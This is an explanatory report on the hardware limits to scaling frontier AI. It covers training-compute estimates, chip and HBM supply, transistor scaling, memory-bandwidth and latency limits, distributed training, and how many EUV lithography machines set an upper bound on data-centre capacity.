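# Hardware limits on frontier AI: chips, memory, power, and whether new transistor materials could relax them

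## What it takes to train and run a frontier AI system

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI models of their time, such as successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They run on AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic these models need, and companies install hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres. Researchers measure the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten. For example, 4e25 FLOP means 4 followed by 25 zeros.

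The computing power used for the largest models has grown several-fold a year since 2020. Many forecasts of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though forecasters' definitions differ) assume this growth will continue. But there are limits to how quickly manufacturers and utilities can expand the supply of chips, fast memory and electric power. Will hardware slow AI before it reaches AGI? Could new device technology, such as transistors made from graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), prevent that?

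### Training, inference and the demand for computing

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input text. Training is the computation that sets the parameters. The developer's software runs the model on a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference is running the finished model, when the parameters stay fixed and the chips compute one output token after another. A training run ends after weeks or months, while inference continues for as long as people use the model.

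Training and running a frontier AI system both take a great deal of hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and development and inference for around a billion users. In 2024, research and development took a larger share, most of it for experiments rather than final training runs. A chip shortage can therefore lead to fewer experiments or rationed service well before it shrinks the largest training run.

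Developers keep buying more compute because the results of larger runs have been fairly predictable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained many small models on compute budgets between 6e18 and 1e22 FLOP and found, for each budget, the balance of model size and data that gave the lowest prediction error. The best number of training tokens grew as the budget raised to the power 0.53, so a hundredfold larger budget calls for about eleven times the data and about nine times the parameters. Extended to 3.8e25 FLOP, the fitted curve gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built a model with 405 billion parameters. A related forecast of the model's score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, was only slightly too low, despite extrapolating over nearly four orders of magnitude.

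Spending on a bigger cluster is less risky when a company can estimate the gain in advance. Epoch AI estimates that the resulting growth in training computation for frontier language models has been about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

The relation is looser than that trend suggests, because better methods can replace some computation, at least for a while. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got a better model with less total compute by concentrating on post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals, even though xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model to that date.

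### One training run, worked through

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is the best-documented run of its size. Meta used about 16,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. An H100 can do about 1e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a format that stores each number in 16 binary digits. In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Meta's engineers reported utilisation of 38% to 43% depending on the set-up. Epoch AI gives the length of the run as 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. The total follows by multiplication:

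16,000 chips × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 6.2 million seconds ≈ 4e25 FLOP

A single H100 at the same utilisation would have needed more than 3,000 years. The model's size and training data give the same total. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out the adjustments, so the total is 6 × 402 billion parameters × 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 4e25 operations.

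The model is too big to fit in one chip's memory. At two bytes per parameter, its 405 billion parameters fill 810 gigabytes, and each H100 in Meta's cluster had 80 gigabytes. Training also takes memory for pending adjustments to the parameters and other intermediate results. Meta's engineers therefore divided the model's layers into 16 stages and split the arithmetic of each stage across 8 chips, so that a group of 128 chips handled the whole model. In the main configuration, 128 such groups worked on different text at the same time and then pooled their adjustments, using all 16,384 chips. So every training step required the chips to exchange data as well as do arithmetic.

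Few developers have published comparable figures since, so most of the larger numbers are outside estimates. Epoch AI derives its figures from reported hardware and training time where it can. Otherwise it often works backwards from benchmark scores, a method that missed by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models of known size. The only estimates for Anthropic's Mythos are informal calculations on the forum LessWrong. *My picture of the present in AI* assumes 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation and at 8-bit precision, which doubles the rate per chip, and arrives at 1.3e27 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same figure and says it probably applies to Mythos 5. Both estimates are inferred from the hardware that Anthropic plausibly had.

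| Model | Developer | Released | Training FLOP | Multiple of Llama 3.1 405B | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1e25 | 0.6 | Estimate from hardware and duration |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 3.8e25 | 1 | Developer's own figure |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 2025 | 6.4e25 | 1.7 | Low-precision estimate |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 2025 | 4.6e26 | 12 | Estimate from hardware, duration and company statements |
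| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | about 5e26 | 13 | Outside estimate; largest known run |
| Mythos | Anthropic | 2026 | about 1e27 | 26 | Forum guess |

From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the record for training compute rose about 24-fold in a little over two years, or nearly 4 times a year. That is at the low end of Epoch AI's range, though an estimate based on two models is crude. Lee calculated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, 2025).

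### From a design to a working data centre

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and Google (the TPU), Amazon (Trainium), AMD and Huawei design others. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer. Successive generations of Google's TPU came 15 to 27 months apart. Designers tailor each chip to one process node, a generation of manufacturing such as "3 nm" (the name no longer corresponds to a physical length).

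Nvidia, like Google, Amazon and AMD, then sends its design to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC makes them on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. Its machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch away the exposed parts. They repeat this process through hundreds of steps, building first the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print with it. A leading-edge wafer generally spends three months or more in the factory. Each finished wafer yields dozens of usable processor dies (also called logic dies), the rectangles that do the arithmetic.

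Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, with vertical wires running through the silicon. HBM is now the most expensive component of an AI chip. The memory makers ship it to TSMC for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon whose dense wiring connects them. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. An H100 package has room for six stacks around the processor, and the server version uses five.

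Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about 10 weeks (range 8 to 14) before the designer sells the completed chip. Testing and cutting the wafer take one to four of those weeks, and packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight. The HBM must be available when packaging begins.

The packaged chip then goes into a server. Meta designed its own servers, while other buyers get theirs from companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn. In the Llama 3 cluster, each server held eight H100s and two ordinary processors, each rack held two servers, and layers of network switches connected 24,000 chips inside one building. The building also has to supply storage, cooling and power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that an Nvidia chip goes live between six weeks and six months after it is sold. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this equipment and rent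 most of what they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

On these figures, a wafer that enters TSMC's factory today becomes working capacity in roughly seven to eleven months. But if the factories are full, someone must first build and equip a new one, which takes years.

### What a transistor does, and why smaller ones were better

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. Current can pass between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a strip of semiconductor called the channel. A thin layer of insulator separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate. A voltage on the gate draws mobile charge into the channel, which lets current flow. Without that voltage, the current almost stops. Engineers treat the two states as 1 and 0. Two transistors in a row pass current only if both are on, which is the logical operation AND. Larger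 arrangements of transistors can add and multiply. An H100 contains about 80 billion transistors.

For decades engineers improved chips mainly by shrinking their transistors. Suppose they reduce every dimension of a transistor, and its operating voltage, to 70% of the old value. Its area falls to about half, so twice as many fit on a wafer. Less charge has to move a shorter distance, so the transistor switches in about 70% of the time and the chip can run about 1.4 times as fast. The energy used each time it switches falls to about a third (0.7 cubed). Even at the higher speed, each transistor draws about half the power, so twice as many give off no more heat than before. This is called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974.

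A fab processes a wafer as a whole, so printing twice as many transistors on it takes broadly the same steps. Each transistor therefore got cheaper as long as the cost of a wafer rose more slowly than the number of transistors on it.

Shrinking transistors stopped bringing its full benefits in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage without too much current leaking through switched-off transistors. Density kept rising, and AI chips have also gained from better architecture and less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, and that designers have already taken most of the easy gains from lower precision by going from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits.

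On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.6 times a year accounts for a little under 30% of growth of 5 times a year. An Epoch AI analysis that IAPS cites similarly attributes about 27% of past growth to better chips, 40% to using more of them and 33% to longer runs. So even if a transistor kept chips improving at the old rate, most of the growth would have to come from somewhere else.

### The scarcest input sets the output

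In economics, a constraint binds when relaxing it would raise output. Suppose the industry has enough logic dies for 100,000 AI chips a month, enough packaging for 80,000 and enough HBM for 60,000. It can make only 60,000 chips a month, and more logic dies would not change that. Doubling the supply of HBM would raise output only to 80,000, because packaging would then bind.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded packaging capacity, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the bottleneck during 2025. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027 and the supply of advanced logic to tighten as AI chips move to the 3 nm node. Logic has so far been less of a constraint because AI companies can outbid the phone and computer makers that buy the same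 wafers. Hardly anyone outside AI buys HBM or CoWoS packaging capacity, so AI companies can gain little of either by outbidding other industries.

An AI developer can expand its computing faster than the total supply grows by taking a larger share from other users of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, while Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4 times a year. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing, which leaves room for a one-time three- to fivefold increase even if the total stayed the same.

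It is harder to predict which limit will constrain training in later years. Epoch AI examined how far training could grow by 2030 given limits on electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and the "latency wall", a limit set by delays in steps that must happen one after another. It expected power to be the tightest limit and chip manufacturing the next, if developers were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The HBM shortage of 2025 does not contradict that forecast, because the shortage affects how many chips can be produced in a given year, while the forecast is about the largest training run possible in 2030.

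The value of a new kind of transistor depends on which input is scarce. If electric power is scarce, a transistor that uses less energy allows more computation from the same supply. If high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce, a better logic transistor does not increase the number of finished chips unless manufacturers can also use it to make memory or to reduce the amount of memory each chip needs.

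## Calculating the limits set by memory speed and communication delay

Chip and network specifications are enough to estimate how much time AI chips lose waiting for data or for one another, and how large a training run could grow before adding chips stopped making it faster.

### Arithmetic per byte

An H100 does about 1e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and reads about 3.35e12 bytes per second from its high-bandwidth memory. This reading speed is its memory bandwidth. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the chip's break-even point:

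1e15 FLOP/s ÷ 3.35e12 bytes/s ≈ 300 FLOP per byte

A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does for each byte it reads. Arithmetic limits the H100's speed only when this number is above 300. Below that, the chip has to wait for data, so faster arithmetic would not help.

In a language model, the intensity depends mainly on how many tokens the chip processes together. Each parameter requires two FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition, and occupies two bytes at 16-bit precision. A chip that processes one token at a time therefore does 1 FLOP per byte and uses about 1/300 of its arithmetic capacity. If it processes 300 tokens together, it uses each parameter 300 times per read, which is just enough to use its full capacity. At 8-bit precision, the H100 does twice as many operations per second, but each parameter takes up half as many bytes, so the chip still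 needs to process about 300 tokens together.

The chip must also read the input to each layer and write the output. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) includes this traffic. For a matrix multiplication with dimensions M, N and K at 8-bit precision, the H100 stays busy only if 1/M + 1/N + 1/K is at most about 1/299. If the three dimensions are equal, each must be at least about 900. Dividing a multiplication among more chips during training makes at least one dimension smaller on each chip, so this condition becomes harder to meet.

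### Serving one user and serving many

Consider a model with 100 billion active parameters, stored at one byte each. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. Many recent models divide their layers into "experts" and send each token through only some of them. Suppose one chip holds the model, reads 8 terabytes per second and does 4e15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, which is close to the specification of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. To produce one token for one user, it must read 100 gigabytes:

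100e9 bytes ÷ 8e12 bytes/s = 12.5 ms per token, or 80 tokens per second

The arithmetic takes only 0.05 ms, so a chip with faster transistors and the same memory would give this user almost no extra speed. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip cannot simply work on later tokens at the same time. Developers can partly get around this by having a smaller model guess a few tokens ahead and having the large model check them together. At 80 tokens per second, a model takes about 21 minutes to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers.

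Spreading the model over eight chips cuts the reading time to about 1.6 ms per token, because each chip reads only its share. But the chips have to combine their results inside every layer, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the delay of one such exchange among eight GPUs at around 10 microseconds. With two exchanges per layer and 100 layers, the delays add about 2 ms per token, which is more than the reading time.

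Batching makes better use of the chip by reading the parameters once and applying them to the next token of every user in the batch. With 250 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and the chip could in principle produce 20,000 tokens per second instead of 80, with no loss of speed for any user. A model with many experts needs a larger batch to reach the same efficiency because each expert processes only some of the tokens.

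In practice, memory often fills up first. To produce each new token, the model uses intermediate results, called keys and values, from every earlier token. The chip stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. Llama 3.1 405B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 126 layers, or about 258 kilobytes per token at one byte per number. A text of 128,000 tokens, about the longest the model accepts, takes up 33 gigabytes. Batching does not reduce the storage or reading needed per user, because each user has a separate cache and the chip has to read all of it for every new token.

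Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model needs the same amount of cache per token and the chip has 192 gigabytes of memory. The parameters leave 92 gigabytes for caches, which gives these results:

| Users at once | Text per user | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very short | 100 GB | 12.5 ms | 80 | 80 |
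| 44 | 8,000 tokens | 191 GB | 24 ms | 42 | about 1,800 |
| 2 | 128,000 tokens | 166 GB | 21 ms | 48 | 96 |

With long contexts, the chip can serve only two users, and its total output falls by about 95%. Even 44 users are far too few to keep the arithmetic units busy. Long contexts therefore need both more and faster memory.

Model design can shrink the cache considerably. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, stores only 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 35 kilobytes per token at one byte per number. At that size, the same chip could hold the caches for 20 users with 128,000-token texts and would produce about 840 tokens per second.

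### Dividing a training run among chips

Training does not have to wait for users, so developers can process millions of tokens in each batch. A training batch is the set of tokens that the chips process between parameter updates. But a large cluster has to divide each batch among many chips.

For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta combined data parallelism (different text for each copy of the model), pipeline parallelism (different layers on different chips) and tensor parallelism (several chips sharing each multiplication). Models with experts also allow expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips.

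All four methods have drawbacks. Copies of the model must exchange their adjustments after every batch, and chips that share a multiplication must exchange results within every layer. In a pipeline, the later stages are idle until the first results reach them. If a pipeline has N stages and the developer cuts the batch into m pieces, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle for (N − 1)/(N − 1 + m) of the time. For 16 stages, that is 48% with 16 pieces and 19% with 64. But with smaller pieces, each chip processes fewer tokens together, which lowers arithmetic intensity. Better schedules can remove the idle time, though they too need many pieces.

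Larger batches would ease these problems, but only up to a point. The training software uses each batch to estimate how it should adjust the parameters. A bigger batch makes the estimate more accurate, but once the estimate is good, more tokens add little. OpenAI researchers proposed this formula in 2018:

improvement per update = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

When the batch size equals the noise scale, an update achieves half the maximum improvement. Doubling the batch raises this to two-thirds, and doubling it again raises it to 80%. These diminishing returns set in at the critical batch size, which is roughly equal to the noise scale. Larger batches use much more computation but only slightly reduce the number of updates needed.

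The critical batch size rises as a model improves, because it takes more data to detect smaller errors. How quickly it rises is uncertain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with training compute to the power 1/6, so a run with a million times more compute could use batches ten times as large. DeepSeek researchers reported a power of about 0.33, which would allow batches nearly a hundred times as large. More recently, a 2025 study by Bergsma and colleagues, cited in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. If developers scale data and model size together, that corresponds to a power of about 1/4, between the other two figures.

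Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on H100s and searched for the fastest way to divide the work. They found that efficiency starts to drop at about 2e28 FLOP, where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The drop is mainly caused by limited network bandwidth between servers. A run of that size would need about 2.5 million H100s even if they all ran at full 16-bit speed.

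This limit takes effect gradually. In one typical case, utilisation is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of chips, so a developer with 16 times as many chips would have half the utilisation but still get eight times as much computation.

### The latency wall

Delay sets a harder limit. The chips cannot start on a layer until they have finished the previous one, and they cannot start the next batch until they have updated the parameters. So:

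minimum training time = number of sequential batches × minimum delay per batch

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count four matrix multiplications per layer, two on the way forward and two on the way back. They assume a minimum delay of 9 microseconds for each, including communication. A model with 100 layers then needs at least 3.6 ms per batch, however many chips work on it. Three months is long enough for about 2.2 billion batches. At 4 million tokens per batch, that makes 8.8e15 tokens. A common rule, called Chinchilla scaling after the DeepMind model that introduced it, recommends 20 tokens per parameter, so the model would have 440 trillion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the total is:

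6 × 4.4e14 parameters × 8.8e15 tokens ≈ 2e31 FLOP

Under these assumptions, no number of H100s could complete a larger run in three months. The delays hardly matter in current runs, where a single matrix multiplication typically takes 1 to 10 ms, but they become important in very large runs because the batches must follow one another much more quickly.

The limit is also very sensitive to the assumptions. Halving the delay, doubling the batch size or doubling the length of the run would each raise it fourfold, because a run that can process twice as many tokens can also train a model twice as large.

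Epoch AI put the latency wall at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. This range includes Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figure but is based on quite different assumptions. The table compares their calculation with one of Epoch AI's worked cases. The number of layers in that case follows from its other figures.

| | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per batch | 4 million | 60 million |
| Length of run | 3 months | 9 months |
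| Minimum delay per layer, per batch | 36 microseconds | 400 microseconds |
| Layers | 100 | about 730 |
| Largest possible run | 2e31 FLOP | 7e30 FLOP |

Epoch AI's larger batches and longer run allow 45 times as many tokens. But its delay per layer is 11 times as long, because it counts twice as many multiplications and includes exchanges among many servers. Its model also has about seven times as many layers. The longer delay and extra layers reduce the number of tokens about 80-fold, so the run processes slightly more than half as many tokens and uses about 0.3 times the FLOP. Epoch AI's full range also allows for batches that grow with model size, which raises the limit.

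Mythos took roughly 1e27 FLOP to train, according to informal estimates. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, it would reach 2e28 FLOP about two years after Mythos and 2e31 FLOP about six years after. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also calculated how much the point at which efficiency starts to fall would shift with better hardware or larger batches. Their baseline uses NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, only within servers of eight GPUs.

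| Change | Efficiency starts to fall at |
|---|---|
| None: H100s with a standard network | 2e28 FLOP |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1e29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4e29 FLOP |
| Both hardware changes | 5e31 FLOP |
| Batch size grows as DeepSeek researchers reported | 3e33 FLOP |

Faster networks and shorter delays help much more together than separately. The combined figure exceeds the original latency wall because cutting delays tenfold raises the wall a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut may be the most that current types of hardware can achieve, since it would bring the delay between chips to only a few times the delay of reading a chip's own memory.

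Larger batches could help more than either hardware change, but the evidence is weaker. DeepSeek trained many of its models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and the same relation may not hold for other models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the resulting estimate rather optimistic.

### Training across distant sites

A developer that connects several data centres can draw on electric power from different places, but signals take longer to travel between them. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km loop connecting the main data-centre regions of the United States. A signal takes 55 ms to go around it, and combining the adjustments from all sites takes two trips, or 110 ms. In a 300-day run, that leaves time for:

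300 days ÷ 110 ms ≈ 240 million updates

With 60 million tokens per batch, this would be enough for a run of about 6e31 FLOP, so distance alone does not prevent runs thousands of times larger than today's.

Bandwidth between the sites is a tighter limit. Epoch AI calculated that a single 51.2-terabit-per-second network switch would take about 5 seconds to send the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would limit a 300-day training run to 3e28 FLOP. Epoch AI expects developers to be able to build links of 4 to 20 petabits (thousands of terabits) per second by 2030, which would allow 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

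In its later article on decentralised training, Epoch AI modelled a 10 GW run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fibre. The run would use 5e28 FLOP over about 100 days to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each batch would contain 1.1 billion tokens, a size Epoch AI extrapolated from the results of Bergsma and colleagues. With batches this large, the sites would have to exchange adjustments only once every 4.8 seconds. Each exchange would take about 220 ms over links of 6 petabits per second, so training would take at most 5% longer, even if all computation stopped during each exchange. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

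This result depends heavily on the batch size. With batches of 63 million tokens, DeepSeek-V3's largest, the same run would need an update every 0.27 seconds. Exchanges of 220 ms could then make the run about 80% longer, unless the chips kept computing during them. More fibre would shorten the exchanges, but each would still take at least about 25 ms because of the distance.

Companies already train models across separate buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta has done this with more than 100,000 GPUs since Llama 4. Meta uses data parallelism between buildings because the chips can exchange most of the adjustments to the model while they compute. Only 11.3% of the network traffic crosses between buildings, and 99% of that traffic arrives within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building.

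Li and colleagues expect connections between regions more than 200 km apart to have delays of up to several milliseconds and much less bandwidth per chip. They also found that data parallelism becomes less suitable as a model gains more experts, because the copies of the model have more parameters to synchronise. There is less public evidence for longer distances, although Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

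Another option is to exchange adjustments less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then average their changes. If they do this every 100 steps, they communicate about a hundredth as often. However, the averaged update has lower quality, according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026).

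*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo and its variants have worked for models of up to 10 billion parameters, with up to 500 times less communication. Most of those tests measured prediction error, and researchers know less about how well the models perform on practical tasks after further training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a newer version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model performed as well on standard benchmarks as one trained in a single data centre, but it has only about 3% as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. The method may work at larger scales, since *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which it became more effective as models grew.

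Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to run, and to link distant sites only if one place cannot supply enough power. It also says that much of the computing in a run of this size would probably go to generating training data and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. Different sites can generate these attempts with little communication. But generating them is inference, so memory bandwidth and the key-value cache would limit that part of training too.

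## Counting chip parts and the machines that make them

Network delays allow training runs more than ten times larger than today's, but only if manufacturers make enough chips. Chipmakers publish little about their capacity, so analysts estimate it. Epoch AI starts with the number of AI chips sold and works back to the parts that went into them. Another approach starts with the machines that print chips and estimates how much computing they could supply in 2030.

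### Working back from chip sales

Epoch AI starts from its estimates of how many AI chips Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold or installed in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Because the model uses a 10-week lag between logic wafer and sale, and a quarter has 13 weeks, it assigns 10/13 (77%) of the logic wafers to the quarter before the sale. For packaging and HBM, where the lag is slightly shorter, it assigns two-thirds to that earlier quarter.

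Some chips had used up parts but had not yet reached a customer. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Accounting rules value inventory at production cost, so dividing the AI share of that sum by the estimated production cost per chip gives a rough count of unsold chips.

The next step turns chips into wafers:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

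Die yield is the fraction of dies that work, typically 50% to 85% at advanced nodes. Packaging yield is the fraction of packages that survive assembly. If a wafer has room for the dies of 30 chips, 70% of the dies work, and 95% of the packages survive, then a million chips need about 50,000 wafers. A failed package also destroys the memory attached to it, so the model raises its estimate of HBM consumption to account for packaging failures.

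Estimating total supply takes a different method for each part. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by an assumed price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025 TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At $20,000 each that makes 400,000 wafers, or about 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90% of the market. For packaging, the model draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity:

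| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–110,000 |

It measures HBM in dollars, using the memory maker Micron's estimates that the world market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

Nearly all of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how much uncertainty in the inputs affects the estimate, but it does not reflect errors in the model itself, such as a wrong assumption about what Nvidia's inventory consists of.

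Other analysts' figures are mostly close to Epoch AI's. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC produced 385,000 wafers at 3 nm in the last quarter of 2025, 4% below Epoch AI's figure. JP Morgan put Nvidia's packaging use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, against Epoch AI's 187,000. JP Morgan's 2025 figure for Google's chips, 96,000 wafers, is well above Epoch AI's 81,000, though it may include chips for other companies. These checks are not fully independent, because the trade site SemiWiki supplied some of the capacity figures in Epoch AI's model and some of the estimates used to test it.

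### From packaging to memory, and then logic

According to Epoch AI's summary of the 2025 results, the four designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nm). In the later, more detailed account, the shares are 87% of packaging, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic.

Most of the difference comes from the period each version uses for supply. The summary compares chips from 2025 with packaging capacity from about eight weeks earlier, a window that starts in late 2024, when capacity was smaller. That gives a supply of around 600,000 wafers, while the detailed account implies about 645,000 for the calendar year. The same demand of roughly 560,000 wafers is 93% of the first figure and 87% of the second. The logic estimates differ for a similar reason.

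Epoch AI also says the four designers take 80% to 85% of packaging, a figure that describes the period after the shortage eased. The quarterly figures in its detailed account show that the designers used 98% of packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, but only 83% to 86% for the rest of 2025, as TSMC's monthly capacity grew from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers. Their share of HBM rose from 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 85% in the next quarter and 97% by the end of 2025.

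The HBM share rose because Nvidia's newer chips carry more memory (288 gigabytes in a B300, compared with 80 in an H100) and because Chinese companies, which had been large buyers, lost access when the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024.

AI companies have so far been able to get more logic wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers, but they are running out of other buyers to outbid. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which would leave 14% for everyone else. Their figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because they leave out 5 nm wafers and include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers.

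Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. For about two years, TSMC cannot add enough equipment to meet demand because it lacks cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where the machines stand. Packaging is easier to expand because other companies, such as Amkor and ASE, can do some of it, and Intel has a competing technology. In October 2026 TSMC still described demand for its CoWoS packaging as strong but said it would ensure enough capacity for its customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

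### How much computing the EUV machines allow

Cleanrooms take two to three years to build. If companies build enough of them, the next limit may be the machines that go inside. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, Dylan Patel argues that ASML's EUV machines will become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, where Chiam and colleagues also work. He says the firm gets about 60% of its business from the industry and 40% from hedge funds. These customers pay for accurate data, but the firm also benefits from talk of shortages because it sells data on them.

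Patel calculates what it takes to fill one gigawatt (GW) of data-centre capacity with Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips that follows Blackwell. It needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, and around 20 of them use EUV:

55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million EUV passes

The 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million, which implies about five passes per DRAM wafer. Patel assumes that an EUV machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

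75 wafers/hour × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

So a gigawatt needs about 3.4 machines working for a year, which he rounds to 3.5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines. Adding 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and gradually more until ASML makes 100 a year gives about 700 by the end of 2030:

700 machines ÷ 3.5 machines per GW = 200 GW a year

For comparison, Patel expects the United States to add about 20 GW of data-centre capacity in 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants 52 GW a year by 2030, and Elon Musk has spoken of 100 GW a year in space. If Anthropic and Google each want about as much as OpenAI, as Patel suggests, the four totals add up to about 256 GW a year.

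The wafer figures agree with other estimates from the same firm. Chiam and colleagues calculate that about 109,000 wafers at 3 nm would make 700,000 Rubin GPUs. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 GPUs, which leaves 2.9 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the servers, network and cooling. Some of the wafers go to other chips, so the real number of GPUs is a little lower.

### Testing the 200 GW figure

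The calculation assumes AI gets every EUV machine in the world, which Patel says will not happen. Phones, computers and cars will still need advanced chips. If AI gets half the machines, the limit falls to 100 GW.

Faster machines could push it back up. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists ratings of 160 wafers an hour for machines introduced around 2021, 220 for the current model and over 300 for one planned for 2030. Machines in daily production run more slowly than their ratings, but Patel does not explain why he uses only 75. He also ignores future improvements for simplicity.

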